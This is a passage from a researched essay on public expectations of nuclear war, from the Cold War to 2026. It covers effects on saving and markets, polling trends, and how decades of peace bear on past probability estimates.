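Russett and Lackey put more trust in answers from individuals. In an American election survey, they did find that among people who had saved anything, those who feared nuclear war more had saved less. Restricting the comparison to savers is a weakness, because it would leave out anyone so convinced war was coming that they had stopped saving.

According to a grant summary on Grantome, nobody had yet designed a survey to rigorously test the hypothesis that people who expected war saved less. Russett and Slemrod did so by telephone in April and October 1990. Their paper, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, reports that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, as opposed to drawing down their savings. Fear of war was also associated with less favorable changes in saving and with lower planned future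 saving relative to current saving. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, put the sample at 431 Americans and call the Cold War survey evidence tentative.

General pessimism could produce the same result. The high school seniors who expected annihilation tended to be unhappy and alienated, and an adult with that outlook might, for reasons unrelated to nuclear war, see little point in saving. Psychological controls remove this problem only to the extent that they capture the outlook. Low saving could also lead people to expect war, since someone who has failed to save for retirement may find it comforting to think that retirement will never come. Researchers could test for pessimism by asking the same people about misfortunes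 that would not kill them, such as a recession. If expecting a recession were just as strongly associated with low saving, the answers about war would probably reflect general pessimism.

People do seem to save and invest less when they expect to die sooner, if the threat is personal and they have good reason to believe in it. Chow and colleagues describe two studies in Malawi. In one, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. In the other, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around sixty years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

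A stated probability can be distorted and still guide behavior. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found that young people overestimate their chance of dying soon, apparently because they give too much weight to the most salient causes of death. But people's stated survival chances correlated with how much they saved. By analogy, a respondent whose estimate of the chance of nuclear war was inflated by frightening news could still have sincerely believed it.

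### How much less they should have saved

Slemrod checked whether his estimate of 1.7 points was plausible. He assumed that each of the two periods lasted about thirty years and that the perceived chance of a fatal war within that time had varied by 5, 10 or 20 percentage points since 1947. Saving should then have varied by 0.4 to 6.2 points, depending on how willing people are to shift spending between periods. His estimate falls within that range, but the range is so wide that most other estimates would too.

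The probabilities that people gave to pollsters imply far bigger effects. If the annual risk is constant, a 50 percent chance of war within ten years means an 87.5 percent chance within thirty. In Slemrod's model, with the values he chose and the most flexible spending he considered, a person facing no threat saves 29 percent of first-period earnings. A person who fully believed the 87.5 percent figure and expected to die in the war would spend 14 percent more than they earned. With the least flexible spending, saving would drop from 19 percent to 8 percent.

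In the early 1980s, about half of Americans put the chance of war at 50 percent or more. If they had all fully adjusted their saving to that risk, and everyone else had saved as though there were no threat, the national saving rate would have been about 5.5 to 21 percentage points lower. The low end is not absurd, because the United States saved 5.8 points less than the average of Slemrod's twenty countries. But so did Sweden, where far fewer people expected war.

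The cross-country estimate looks too large when applied to changes over time. If national saving falls by 4.1 points when ten more people in a hundred expect war, each of those ten would have to cut saving by 41 percent of income, assuming that incomes are equal and nobody else changes. Between 1951 and 1959, the share of Americans with an opinion who expected a world war within five years fell by 57 points, which implies that saving should have risen by more than twenty points. Between 1983 and 1989, the share who gave even odds or more of a world war within ten years fell by 23 points, which implies a rise of about nine points. Yet American households saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983. Most of the 4.1 points probably reflects other differences between countries. The 1.7 points from the American series is easier to believe, but it would mean that people acted on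 only a small part of the risk they stated.

### Stress and caution

Fear might make people spend more without changing their beliefs, so even a real effect on saving would not prove that they believed their numbers. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong, 2026) compares Italian households that felt the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, but whose homes were undamaged, with households at similar distances from the epicenter that had not felt it. The households that felt the earthquake gave more impatient answers about money now versus money later, and those with some savings to draw on spent 11 percent more on everyday consumption.

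Fear of an early death could explain the change in patience only if people thought they had lost much of their remaining lives. A 40-year-old, for example, would have had to believe they had lost half their remaining years. The households also didn't buy more disaster insurance, which they might have done if they thought the danger had grown. Molnar and colleagues think stress is a more likely cause, partly because the old and the unhealthy reacted most. The result means that dread alone could have produced Slemrod's pattern, though it may not carry over to the Cold War, because an earthquake under one's own house is a much stronger shock than a decade of bad news.

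Fear of war can also make people spend less. In *The Impact of Geopolitical Risk on Consumer Expectations and Spending*, Gorodnichenko, Georgarakos and colleagues (2025) gave European households scenarios in which the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East lasted for randomly chosen lengths of time. Households told to expect a longer war foresaw higher inflation and taxes, felt poorer and cut their consumption. UT Austin's *When Foreign Wars Abroad Hit Wallets at Home* (2025) explains that people who fear a worse future spend less today. This does not contradict Slemrod, since these households expected to live through the war and pay for it. Many Americans in the 1950s also expected to survive a world war, so the same forecast could have led some families to spend more and others to save more.

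### Interest rates and share prices

If enough people stop saving because they expect the world to end, borrowers have to offer more to attract money, and interest rates rise. Chow and colleagues show that this follows from most standard models. In the simplest one, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + g/σ

where g is the growth of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to move consumption between years, and ρ is impatience. The annual hazard of extinction adds to ρ almost one for one. Someone who gave a constant 50 percent chance of a fatal war in ten years should therefore have demanded about seven percentage points of extra interest. Long-term American government bonds yielded less than 5 percent throughout the 1950s, before inflation, so investors as a group were not demanding anything like that.

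Investors also seem to have been calm in October 1962, judging by share prices. Chow and colleagues cite a study of stock markets in the United States, Canada and Mexico by Burdekin and Siklos, who concluded that investors saw very little risk of the missile crisis turning nuclear. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. Another study found that shares in American companies more exposed to the Cuban missiles fell further than others, so investors were not ignoring the danger altogether. But share prices are a poor measure of how likely investors thought nuclear war was, because an investor who correctly predicts annihilation can profit only if other people become frightened first.

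The same difficulty affects recent attempts to infer beliefs about AI from bond prices. Expecting either extinction or an economic boom should push interest rates up. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. That could mean that investors thought disaster slightly less likely after each release, that they expected slower growth, or that they expected AI profits to go to wealthy people who save a lot. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone can download.

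*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues by the same logic that if acknowledging a risk of extinction makes people more impatient, it also makes them less willing to invest in preventing it, which makes extinction more likely. This argument is strongest for prevention that pays off only in the distant future. However, antinuclear activists in the 1980s thought war was more likely than the general public did, and they spent their time trying to stop it.

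## The fall in expectations from 1987 and their return after 2022

The share of Americans who told Gallup that a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not fell from 52 percent at the end of 1983 to 49 percent in 1986 and 29 percent by 1989. Most of the American fall came after 1986, but the share in most of Western Europe and in Japan had already dropped by then.

High school seniors became less worried over the same years. In the Michigan surveys, 69.1 percent of the class of 1986 said they worried "often" or "sometimes" about the chance of nuclear war. The share was 52.4 percent in 1989, 33.4 percent in 1992 and 20.0 percent in 1995. The student figures below come from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems*, which covers between 2,502 and 3,370 students from each class. The last column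 gives the American stockpile each September, from counts the government later declassified.

| Class of | Nuclear war (%) | Pollution (%) | Drug abuse (%) | American warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 69.4 | 49.1 | 68.4 | 23,500 |
| 1985 | 64.5 | 46.9 | 69.1 | 23,400 |
| 1986 | 69.1 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 23,300 |
| 1987 | 58.3 | 45.2 | 75.4 | 23,600 |
| 1988 | 57.3 | 45.5 | 78.6 | 23,200 |
| 1989 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 79.5 | 22,200 |
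| 1990 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 82.6 | 21,400 |
| 1991 | 41.5 | 72.1 | 79.5 | 19,000 |
| 1992 | 33.4 | 71.9 | 77.8 | 13,700 |
| 1993 | 28.8 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 11,500 |
| 1994 | 27.9 | 66.5 | 76.7 | 11,000 |
| 1995 | 20.0 | 63.6 | 72.6 | 10,900 |
| 1996 | 21.6 | 62.9 | 71.0 | 11,000 |

Moscow has never published comparable counts. By outside estimates, the Soviet stockpile was around 40,000 warheads in 1986. The world still had more than 40,000 warheads in 1995, roughly a third fewer than at the peak.

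About a third of the fall among students between 1986 and 1995 had happened by the spring 1989 survey, before East Germany opened the Berlin Wall that November. The largest drop in a single year, almost eleven points, came between the spring of 1986 and the spring of 1987, before Reagan and Gorbachev signed their missile treaty. That drop may look larger than it was, because worry had risen in 1986, perhaps partly because of the Chernobyl accident that April. From 1985 to 1987, the fall was only six points.

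Adults' expectations of a world war may have stopped falling before the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989. In the General Social Survey, about 30 percent expected one in both 1989 and 1990. The survey does most of its interviewing in late winter and spring, so the 1989 result came before the opening and the 1990 result came after it.

### Fewer reasons to fire

In September 1989 the United States had only 5 percent fewer warheads than in 1986. Anyone who judged the danger by counting weapons had almost no reason to lower their estimate. But the number of weapons is a poor guide to the chance of war. If we ignore accidents in quiet times, the annual hazard is roughly

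(serious crises per year) × (chance that a crisis turns nuclear)

Suppose the superpowers have one serious crisis every ten years, and each crisis has a 5 percent chance of turning nuclear. The risk is then 0.5 percent a year. If better relations halve both the number of crises and the chance that each turns nuclear, the risk falls to 0.125 percent a year, even if neither side dismantles any warheads.

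By the spring of 1989 the public had good evidence that Soviet intentions had changed. Gorbachev had signed the missile treaty, announced a cut of half a million troops and withdrawn the army from Afghanistan. These steps required military sacrifices, so they were better evidence than friendly speeches. The treaty covered only a small share of the arsenals, but it may have reduced the danger by more than that share suggests. It removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in about ten minutes, which had left Soviet officers very little time to check whether a warning of an attack was false.

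Intentions can change back much faster than arsenals, though. In 1989, anyone estimating the chance of war over the next ten years had to allow for Gorbachev losing power, and hardliners did try to overthrow him in August 1991. A large fall in the estimates was reasonable, but that doesn't show they were accurate before or after it. The 29 percent who still gave even odds or more in 1989 put the risk at 6.7 percent a year or higher, if they meant their answers literally.

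### Relief, silence and other worries

People may also have worried less because nuclear war was in the news less often. The Michigan question was about how often students worried, which depends on how often something reminds them. Their worry about energy shortages also depended on reminders. Although the country continued to rely on oil, that worry fell from 40.4 percent in 1984 to 25.1 percent in 1988, rose to 38.2 percent in 1991, the year of the Gulf War, and fell to 17.9 percent by 1995.

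Declining public attention seems the best explanation for the later part of the fall in nuclear worry. Worry dropped by eight points between 1994 and 1995, although the American stockpile barely changed and relations with Russia were not obviously improving. Declining attention explains Gallup's results less well. After the 1963 test ban, nuclear war all but disappeared as a public issue, yet people's estimates of its likelihood hardly changed. If only attention had fallen in the late 1980s, Gallup's figure should have stayed high too.

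Relief at good news doesn't seem to explain the fall in expectations, because the students' other worries didn't fall too. Between 1986 and 1990 worry about crime rose from 79.4 to 88.8 percent, and worry about race relations from 43.4 to 57.1 percent. A general improvement in mood should have reduced these worries as well, just as happy newspaper articles lowered people's estimates of every kind of risk in Johnson and Tversky's experiment.

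Those increases suggest displacement, the idea that people can worry about only so much, so new problems push out old ones. The timing fits poorly for pollution, even though worry about it rose from 44.2 percent in 1986 to 72.8 percent in 1993. By 1988 nuclear worry had fallen twelve points, while worry about pollution had risen only one. After 1993 worry about pollution fell ten points, but nuclear worry kept falling instead of recovering. Drug abuse fits the early years better, since worry about it rose nine points between 1986 and 1988.

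Adding up all eleven problems on the list gives a rough test of whether students had a fixed amount of worry. The average senior worried at least sometimes about 5.3 of them in 1986, 6.1 in 1993 and 5.4 in 1995. The 1986 and 1995 figures fit a fixed amount, but the 1993 figure doesn't. Diamond and Bachman had also found that students who worried about nuclear war tended to worry about other social issues too, which is the opposite of what displacement within each person would produce. Displacement could still have worked through the news, since a front page has limited space.

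### The Sandia survey

One survey from these years seems to contradict the decline. Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke (1994) reported in *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* that majorities of three very different groups thought nuclear war had become more likely. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs nuclear weapons, paid for the work. The researchers telephoned 1,301 randomly selected households in the summer of 1993. Over the following months they surveyed 1,155 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is critical of nuclear weapons policy, and 1,226 technical staff at four national laboratories, including Sandia and Los Alamos.

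Respondents used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how the breakup of the Soviet Union had changed the chance of two events. These are the results for all three groups together:

| Event | Less likely (%) | No effect (%) | More likely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States fights in a war in which nuclear weapons are used | 43 | 18 | 39 |
| Any country uses nuclear weapons against any other | 21 | 19 | 61 |

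More than half of each group thought the second event had become more likely. This can fit with the fall in expectations from 1987, because the question was about the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991, not the end of the Cold War. A person could believe that the danger fell a great deal under Gorbachev, then rose a little when the breakup left nuclear weapons in Ukraine and Kazakhstan as well as Russia. The scale also recorded the direction of the change, not the level of risk, so someone who thought the chance had risen from 1 to 2 percent would have counted among the 61 percent.

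The questionnaire may have encouraged gloomy answers. Just before these questions, respondents had answered others about the unauthorized use of an American weapon and then about an accidental nuclear explosion, so frightening examples were fresh in their minds. Many members of the public were also badly informed: 78 percent said that Germany had nuclear weapons, 66 percent said Japan did and 53 percent said Canada did. People who thought more countries had the bomb were more likely to expect it to spread further, though the link was weak.

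Dislike of nuclear weapons does not easily explain the differences between the groups. Laboratory staff rated the risks of making, moving and storing American weapons about half as high as the other groups did. Yet about half of them thought the chance of the United States fighting a nuclear war had risen, compared with about 40 percent of the public and slightly under a third of the Union of Concerned Scientists group. If people who disliked the weapons more had judged every nuclear danger greater, this order would have been reversed. Some laboratory staff may have had a professional interest in a continuing threat, although two of the four laboratories did not normally do weapons research.

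Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also asked people to rank five world problems. All three groups put the spread of nuclear weapons second, behind hunger and ahead of AIDS, drug trafficking and global warming. In the same year, fewer than three in ten high school seniors worried about nuclear war at least sometimes. The two questions differ, but the contrast fits Fiske's account, in which the public took the danger seriously mainly when asked about it.

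### Italy in the spring of 2022

Expectations of a world war jumped after the September 11 attacks, but the risk of nuclear war did not become front-page news again until February 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24 and put its nuclear forces on high alert three days later. By then the world had fewer than 13,000 nuclear weapons, about a fifth of the number in 1986.

Lauriola and colleagues also searched the websites of 22 Italian news outlets for headlines about the war, covering the fifteen days before each survey of their panel of 397 people. They found 921 headlines in March, 355 in May and 127 in July. Software compared these with a list of more than 8,000 Italian words, each of which linguists had linked to one of eight emotions, and calculated the share of words that expressed each emotion. "Ghostly and Silent Kiev, many flee or hide" scored high for fear. Words of fear were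 about twice as common in March as in the later months, and words of joy half as common. The other six emotions didn't change significantly.

The participants, whose average age was 28, came from an online panel, and 383 of them answered the last survey. They rated on seven-point scales how worried, afraid and nervous the possibility of nuclear world war made them. They also rated how probable it was, including once as if they were military analysts looking coldly at the facts. Worry fell quickly between March and May and more slowly afterward, much like the fear in the headlines. Perceived probability fell at a steady pace, which the researchers compare to the shrinking number of headlines. The researchers suggest that the tone of the news may have affected people's feelings, and that the amount of news may have affected their probability estimates through availability, the tendency to judge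 events as more likely when they come to mind easily.

Whether news volume followed the same pattern as the probability estimates depends on how volume is measured. In proportional terms, the number of headlines declined steadily, by a little over 60 percent from March to May and again from May to July. In absolute terms, it fell by 566 and then by 228, which resembles the pattern of worry more than that of the probability estimates. Participants' reports of how much news they followed also fell quickly and then slowly. With only three surveys, either resemblance could easily be a coincidence, and the study did not link what each person read to that person's answers.

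The panel also started too late to capture the height of the alarm. Italian Google searches for "nuclear war" peaked on the day of the invasion and had halved by March 13, when the first survey went out. Women began with higher ratings than men for both worry and probability. According to the study's abstract, women were more resistant to change, but in the detailed results their ratings fell faster than men's.

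### American polls since the invasion

American polls taken before and after the invasion hint that worry about one danger spread to others. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC, has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that particular nuclear programs directly threaten the United States. A few days before the invasion, 43 percent were extremely or very concerned about Iran's program and 45 percent about North Korea's. A month later the figures were 48 and 51 percent, although the invasion had not changed either program. Increases of this size are near the limit of what chance could produce. Some people may also have reasoned that if one hostile government could act so recklessly, others might too.

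Concern about Russia itself has since declined. AP-NORC repeated several of its March 2022 questions in February 2026:

| Answer | March 2022 (%) | February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The war has raised the chance of nuclear use somewhere | 71 | 49 |
| Extremely or very concerned about a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine | 61 | 43 |
| The same, on other European countries | 50 | 32 |
| The same, on the United States | 45 | 36 |
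| The same, on the place where they live | 31 | 26 |

The wording of the first question changed from "Russia's invasion of Ukraine" in 2022 to "the war between Russia and Ukraine" in 2026, which may explain a little of the change in responses. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired on February 5, 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*. The later poll came two weeks after that, and the expiry evidently had not brought concern about Russia back to its 2022 level.

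Official estimates gave some support to the public's alarm in 2022. According to Bunn's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026), American agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The overall risk also depended on how likely that threat was. If the chance of Ukraine threatening Crimea was, hypothetically, one in five, the probability of nuclear use by this route was 10 percent. Other experts, cited by Lauriola and colleagues, thought escalation to a global nuclear war was a very remote possibility. Because specialists disagreed so widely, it is hard to dismiss the public's alarm as mere fear.

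Personal fear of nuclear war in general has faded less than fear of Russia. YouGov (2025) found that 65 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about experiencing a nuclear war, compared with 69 percent in March 2022, a difference small enough to be chance. In the same poll, taken around the start of November 2025, 46 percent thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 37 percent thought it unlikely. Gallup asked Americans in 1983 about the chance of nuclear war within ten years, also offering answers in words rather than numbers, and between a quarter and a half thought it likely. The expectation of nuclear war was therefore probably about as widespread in 2025 as in 1983, the year of *The Day After*, or more so.

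Almost as many people, 44 percent, told YouGov that terrorists or criminals were likely to use a nuclear weapon in the United States within ten years. Respondents to Nehnevajsa's 1987 survey had also rated the two dangers almost equally.

War with Iran pushed expectations up again in 2026. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,124 Americans between February 28 and March 2, as the fighting began. Forty-four percent saw a greater chance of nuclear war than five years earlier, and 16 percent saw a smaller one. Fifty-four percent saw a greater chance of a world war, up from 46 percent in YouGov's (2026) January 4 poll. In mid-March, 63 percent of likely voters expected a world war within four years, up from 55 percent a year earlier, according to Emerson College Polling's *Democrats Maintain Midterm Advantage* (2026). Three quarters of voters under 50 expected one, compared with 54 percent of older voters.

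British expectations rose as well. YouGov (2026) reported that 53 percent of Britons thought another world war likely within five to ten years, up twelve points from April 2025. UnHerd (2026) reported in mid-March that, in the same poll, the share who thought it unlikely had fallen from 42 to 32 percent. In 1986, only 20 percent of Britons had put the chance of a world war within ten years at half or more. The two polls offered different answers ("fairly likely" in 2026, 5 on a scale of 10 in 1986), but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points.

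A United Nations survey conducted between February and April 2026 found similar pessimism among people who deal with global problems professionally. Its roughly 1,300 responses came from government, business, universities and other organizations. Seventy-six percent expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within seven years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026), and 36 percent expected this within twelve months. A regional war that raised food and fuel prices everywhere might meet that description, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of a nuclear war or even a world war.

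### Expecting war under the other party's president

Recent American polls show a partisan gap that is hard to find in the published results of the 1980s. In 2025, with Donald Trump in office, 57 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told YouGov that a nuclear war involving the United States was likely within ten years. Issues & Insights' *As U.S.-Russia Nuke Deal Expires, 2/3 Of U.S. Voters 'Concerned'* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll in which 75 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans were concerned about nuclear conflict with Russia or China.

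The partisan gap appears to have reversed when the presidency changed hands. In 2023, under Joe Biden, Republicans were seven points more likely than Democrats to see a greater chance of nuclear war than five years before. In 2025, Democrats were 34 points more likely than Republicans to see a greater chance than ten years before. The comparison is rough because the starting points differ, and a Democrat in 2025 was comparing Trump's presidency with Barack Obama's. An older YouGov poll, reposted by New Kontinent, is consistent with this pattern, as a third of Republicans but only a fifth of independents thought a world war very likely within five to ten years.

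Partisans' answers may rest on more than feeling, since an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump's decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026) reports that 92 percent of Democrats had little or no trust in Trump's decisions on nuclear weapons, compared with 20 percent of Republicans. But the two groups reached opposite conclusions about the same president, so many of them must have relied on loyalty or dislike more than on his record with nuclear weapons.

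In Britain, where the government has much less influence over whether a world war begins, the parties differed less. The share expecting a world war ranged from 47 percent of Liberal Democrat voters to 59 percent of Reform UK supporters. Partisanship can't explain most of the American total, because more than a third of Republicans expected a nuclear war under a president from their own party.

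## How far the absence of war scores the estimates

The ten-year window for Gallup's 1983 poll ended in 1993, and the window for the 1986 poll ended in 1996. No world war broke out in either. Anyone who chose 10 on Gallup's scale, meaning war was absolutely certain, was wrong. But anyone who chose 5 had allowed for peace as much as for war, so the outcome is only weak evidence about whether 5 was a good answer. This is partial resolution, because the window has closed on an outcome that every estimate short of certainty allowed for.

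Without a nuclear war, a question about "my lifetime" is settled only when the respondent dies. It is settled for the adults in Pittsburgh and Chicago who have since died, but not for most of the high school seniors of 1982, who are now about 62.

### One outcome for everyone

The usual way to score a stated probability is the Brier penalty, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950:

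penalty = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 50 percent estimate of war scores 0.25 whether or not war happens. A 10 percent estimate scores 0.01 if there is no war and 0.81 if there is. Because there was no war, lower estimates always score better, and an estimate of zero gets the perfect score of 0.

That doesn't make 10 percent the better estimate. If the chance of war really was 50 percent, the person who said 10 percent would still have had an even chance of getting the better score. The mistake would show only over many such decades, as that person's average penalty approached 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the person who said 50 percent.

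A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. One event can't show this, but weather forecasters can check their calibration because they get a new outcome every day. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that for events as unlikely as nuclear use, accurate calibration would take a large number of actual uses and near misses.

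The number of respondents doesn't help either, because the people Gallup questioned in dozens of countries were all forecasting the same event. Greeks score better than Americans for 1981 to 1984 only because fewer of them expected war, so ranking countries by score would just rank them by optimism.

### Nine years and forty-five

A better way to use the outcome is to compare how probable it was under different estimates. For example, one estimate might put the chance of nuclear war at 50 percent per decade and another at 10 percent. If the annual chance of war is constant, the probability of n years without one is 0.5^(n/10) under the first estimate and 0.9^(n/10) under the second. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the absence of war favors the lower estimate.

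| Years without war | Chance if 50% per decade | Chance if 10% per decade | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1981–1989) | 0.54 | 0.91 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 45 (1945–1989) | 0.04 | 0.62 | 14 to 1 |

Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely at the start of 1981 should have given the lower one a 63 percent chance of being right by the end of 1989. Someone who had favored the higher one by three to one should still have favored it, but by less than two to one. The absence of nuclear war in the 1980s was therefore slight evidence against the public's estimates. Forty-five years without nuclear war would be much stronger evidence, enough to turn odds of three to one in favor of the higher hypothesis into nearly five to one against it.

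The evidence is just as slight for lifetime forecasts, even after 44 years. If a senior in 1982 expected to live another 55 years and gave an even chance of annihilation in that time, the forecast implied a 57 percent chance of getting through the first 44 years. A classmate's forecast of 10 percent implied a 92 percent chance. The ratio is 1.6 to 1, about the same as for the nine years in the table.

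How much people should lower their estimate also depends on how firmly they held it. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, starts with a 1 percent annual chance of nuclear war in 1962 and calculates how much 62 years without one should lower it. If the 1 percent is the average of a wide range of possible rates, the estimate falls to about 0.64 percent. If the person was almost sure the rate was close to 1 percent, it falls only to 0.99 percent. Most respondents in the 1980s belong in the first case. Plous could shift their estimates by mentioning a number, so they had little reason to keep them after decades without nuclear war.

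The 14 to 1 figure has a serious weakness because it is calculated with the same hazard for every year from 1945 to 1989. Hellman uses a constant rate to estimate future risk, because nobody knows when the next dangerous period will come, but thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. Lundgren estimates that the risk of war from false alarms and accidents rose sharply in the mid-1970s, when both sides came under pressure to launch on warning. Over the 44-year Cold War, this risk would have totaled 18 percent if every year had been like those before the change, and 71 percent if every year had been like those after it.

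When the risk of war changes like this, peace in one period is poor evidence about the risk in another. An American who gave even odds in 1983 was describing a decade that had opened with a collapse in US-Soviet relations. That person could have agreed that the early 1970s were fairly safe, so the peace of those years does not count against the estimate.

Scoring the full ten years as a single window avoids having to know how each person spread the danger over the decade. Someone who put the chance of war at 50 percent gave a 0.5 probability of no war, and someone who put it at 10 percent gave 0.9. A decade without war therefore favors the lower estimate by 1.8 to 1, and it can provide no more evidence than that between the two. Lower estimates take far longer to tell apart. Even with a constant hazard, it would take about 550 years without war to favor 5 percent per decade over 10 percent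 by 20 to 1.

### If war would have left nobody to ask

Some philosophers have argued that survival is not evidence of safety, because nobody could have observed anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, pointed out that any observer will find that their own species has survived so far. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, concluded that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy all observers. They were writing about asteroids and supervolcanoes, but if a nuclear war would have killed everyone, the same reasoning would make 45 years without one worthless as evidence of safety.

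To illustrate their argument, suppose that each period has a 50 percent chance of a giant eruption, and that life has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. Histories with many eruptions usually end in extinction, so survivors mostly have histories with few. On average, survivors would find an eruption in only one period out of eleven. If they took that as the true rate, the actual rate would be 5.5 times their estimate.

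Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but objects that it takes survival for granted. If eruptions were that frequent, the chance of life lasting even twenty periods would be about six in a million. Life's survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rarer. Thomas shows that this exactly offsets the other effect, so the survivors should trust their records.

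Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from safety. Unlike a human, the Martian could have seen the Earth destroyed, and would surely count a peaceful Cold War as evidence that the danger was lower. Humans now know the same history, so they should draw the same conclusion. But this reasoning depends on a disputed principle, that people should match their beliefs to a known chance even when the event affects how many people will ever exist.

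The fact that people survived the Cold War must raise our estimate of the chance that it was safe, because survival was more likely if it was. The selection argument relies instead on the fact that anyone discussing the Cold War today has survived it, however dangerous it was. As Armstrong's *Anthropics made easy?* explains, that is the chance of survival given that the discussion is taking place, whereas we want the chance that the Cold War was safe given that people survived. Five of the seven people Armstrong asked at or around a conference got this wrong.

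Even someone who accepts the selection argument can't entirely dismiss the peace as evidence, because a nuclear war would probably have left many people alive. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* argues that the strength of this evidence depends on how today's population compares with what it would have been after a war. If a war would have left half as many people alive today, the 14 to 1 ratio shrinks to about 9 to 1. If it would have left a tenth as many, the ratio is about 3 to 1. The ratio would fall to 1 to 1, making the peace no evidence at all, only if a war would have left nobody alive.

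### Counting near misses

The absence of war doesn't show how close the world came to it. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war. Sixty-six tails in a row are reassuring if the coin always fell flat at once, but much less so if it sometimes teetered on its edge first. He also gives the example of the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crash until July 2000. Before then, its tires had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of ordinary airliners' tires, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash also began with a tire failure that punctured a fuel tank.

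This is a good reason to look beyond the outcome, but near misses are hard to turn into a probability. Governments kept many of them secret, so any list is incomplete. Alan Phillips, a campaigner against nuclear weapons, collected twenty mishaps and thought they were only a fraction of the American total. Like Phillips, Lundgren doubles the list to forty to allow for Soviet mishaps.

The chance that each mishap could have led to war is also a guess, and guesses that seem modest individually can together imply an implausibly high chance of war. Phillips suggested 1 percent per mishap, or perhaps as much as 10. With forty independent mishaps, 1 percent gives a 33 percent chance of at least one war, and 10 percent gives 98.5 percent. *Nuclear war anthropics* discusses a 2021 conversation in which the writer Julia Galef noticed the same problem while talking with the philosopher Toby Ord. Galef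 would have given many near misses about a 25 percent chance of becoming a war, "but it starts to add up". The chance of surviving ten of those would be under 6 percent. Either the world was very lucky or the guesses were too high, and the second is more likely unless there is strong independent evidence for them.

The same event can also be evidence of both danger and safety. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 showed that the warning system could fail badly, but also that an officer could catch the failure. Lundgren counts it as the one occasion on which the Soviet command system mistook a mishap for an attack, although the officer, Petrov, reported the alarm as false. Counting it this way puts the estimated risk of war by mishap during the Cold War at 34.9 percent. If the incident had not happened, the estimate would be 14.6 percent, less than half as high.

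Lundgren handles crises differently. For the Cuban crisis, he averages Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates to get 21.3 percent, and assumes that war would have required a major military provocation, such as an invasion of Cuba. No such provocation happened, which suggests that one was less likely than it had seemed, so he lowers the figure to 11.5 percent. But Kennedy's odds were for any war, not just nuclear war, so 21.3 percent may be too high a starting point.

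Together, crises and mishaps give a 44.3 percent chance of nuclear war over the 44 years, or about 12 percent per decade. When Lundgren halves or doubles seven of his assumptions, the 44-year figure ranges from 7.3 to 91.2 percent. Even the highest figure is equivalent to only 42 percent per decade, less than the even odds that half of Americans gave in the early 1980s. But these are averages over the whole Cold War, and Lundgren thinks its later years were more dangerous than most.

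### Warnings that prevent what they predict

War may also fail to occur because people heeded a warning about it. Hellman estimates the risk under current policies and hopes the number will persuade people to change them. If it did, decades of peace would not show that the estimate had been too high.

Suppose that the chance of war in a decade would be 50 percent if nobody reacted, but public alarm cuts it to 25 percent, so the chance of peace is 75 percent. A forecast of a 10 percent chance of war puts the chance of peace at 90 percent. The likelihood ratio is then only 0.9 to 0.75, or 1.2 to 1, so a decade of peace would be almost no evidence against the original warning.

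Anyone who predicted a disaster that didn't happen can use this defense, so it needs evidence that the warning changed something. For the 1980s the evidence is mixed, since Craig and Overpeck disagree about how much the alarm of 1983 changed Reagan's course. Alarm can also raise the danger, because a government that expects to be attacked has a reason to strike first.

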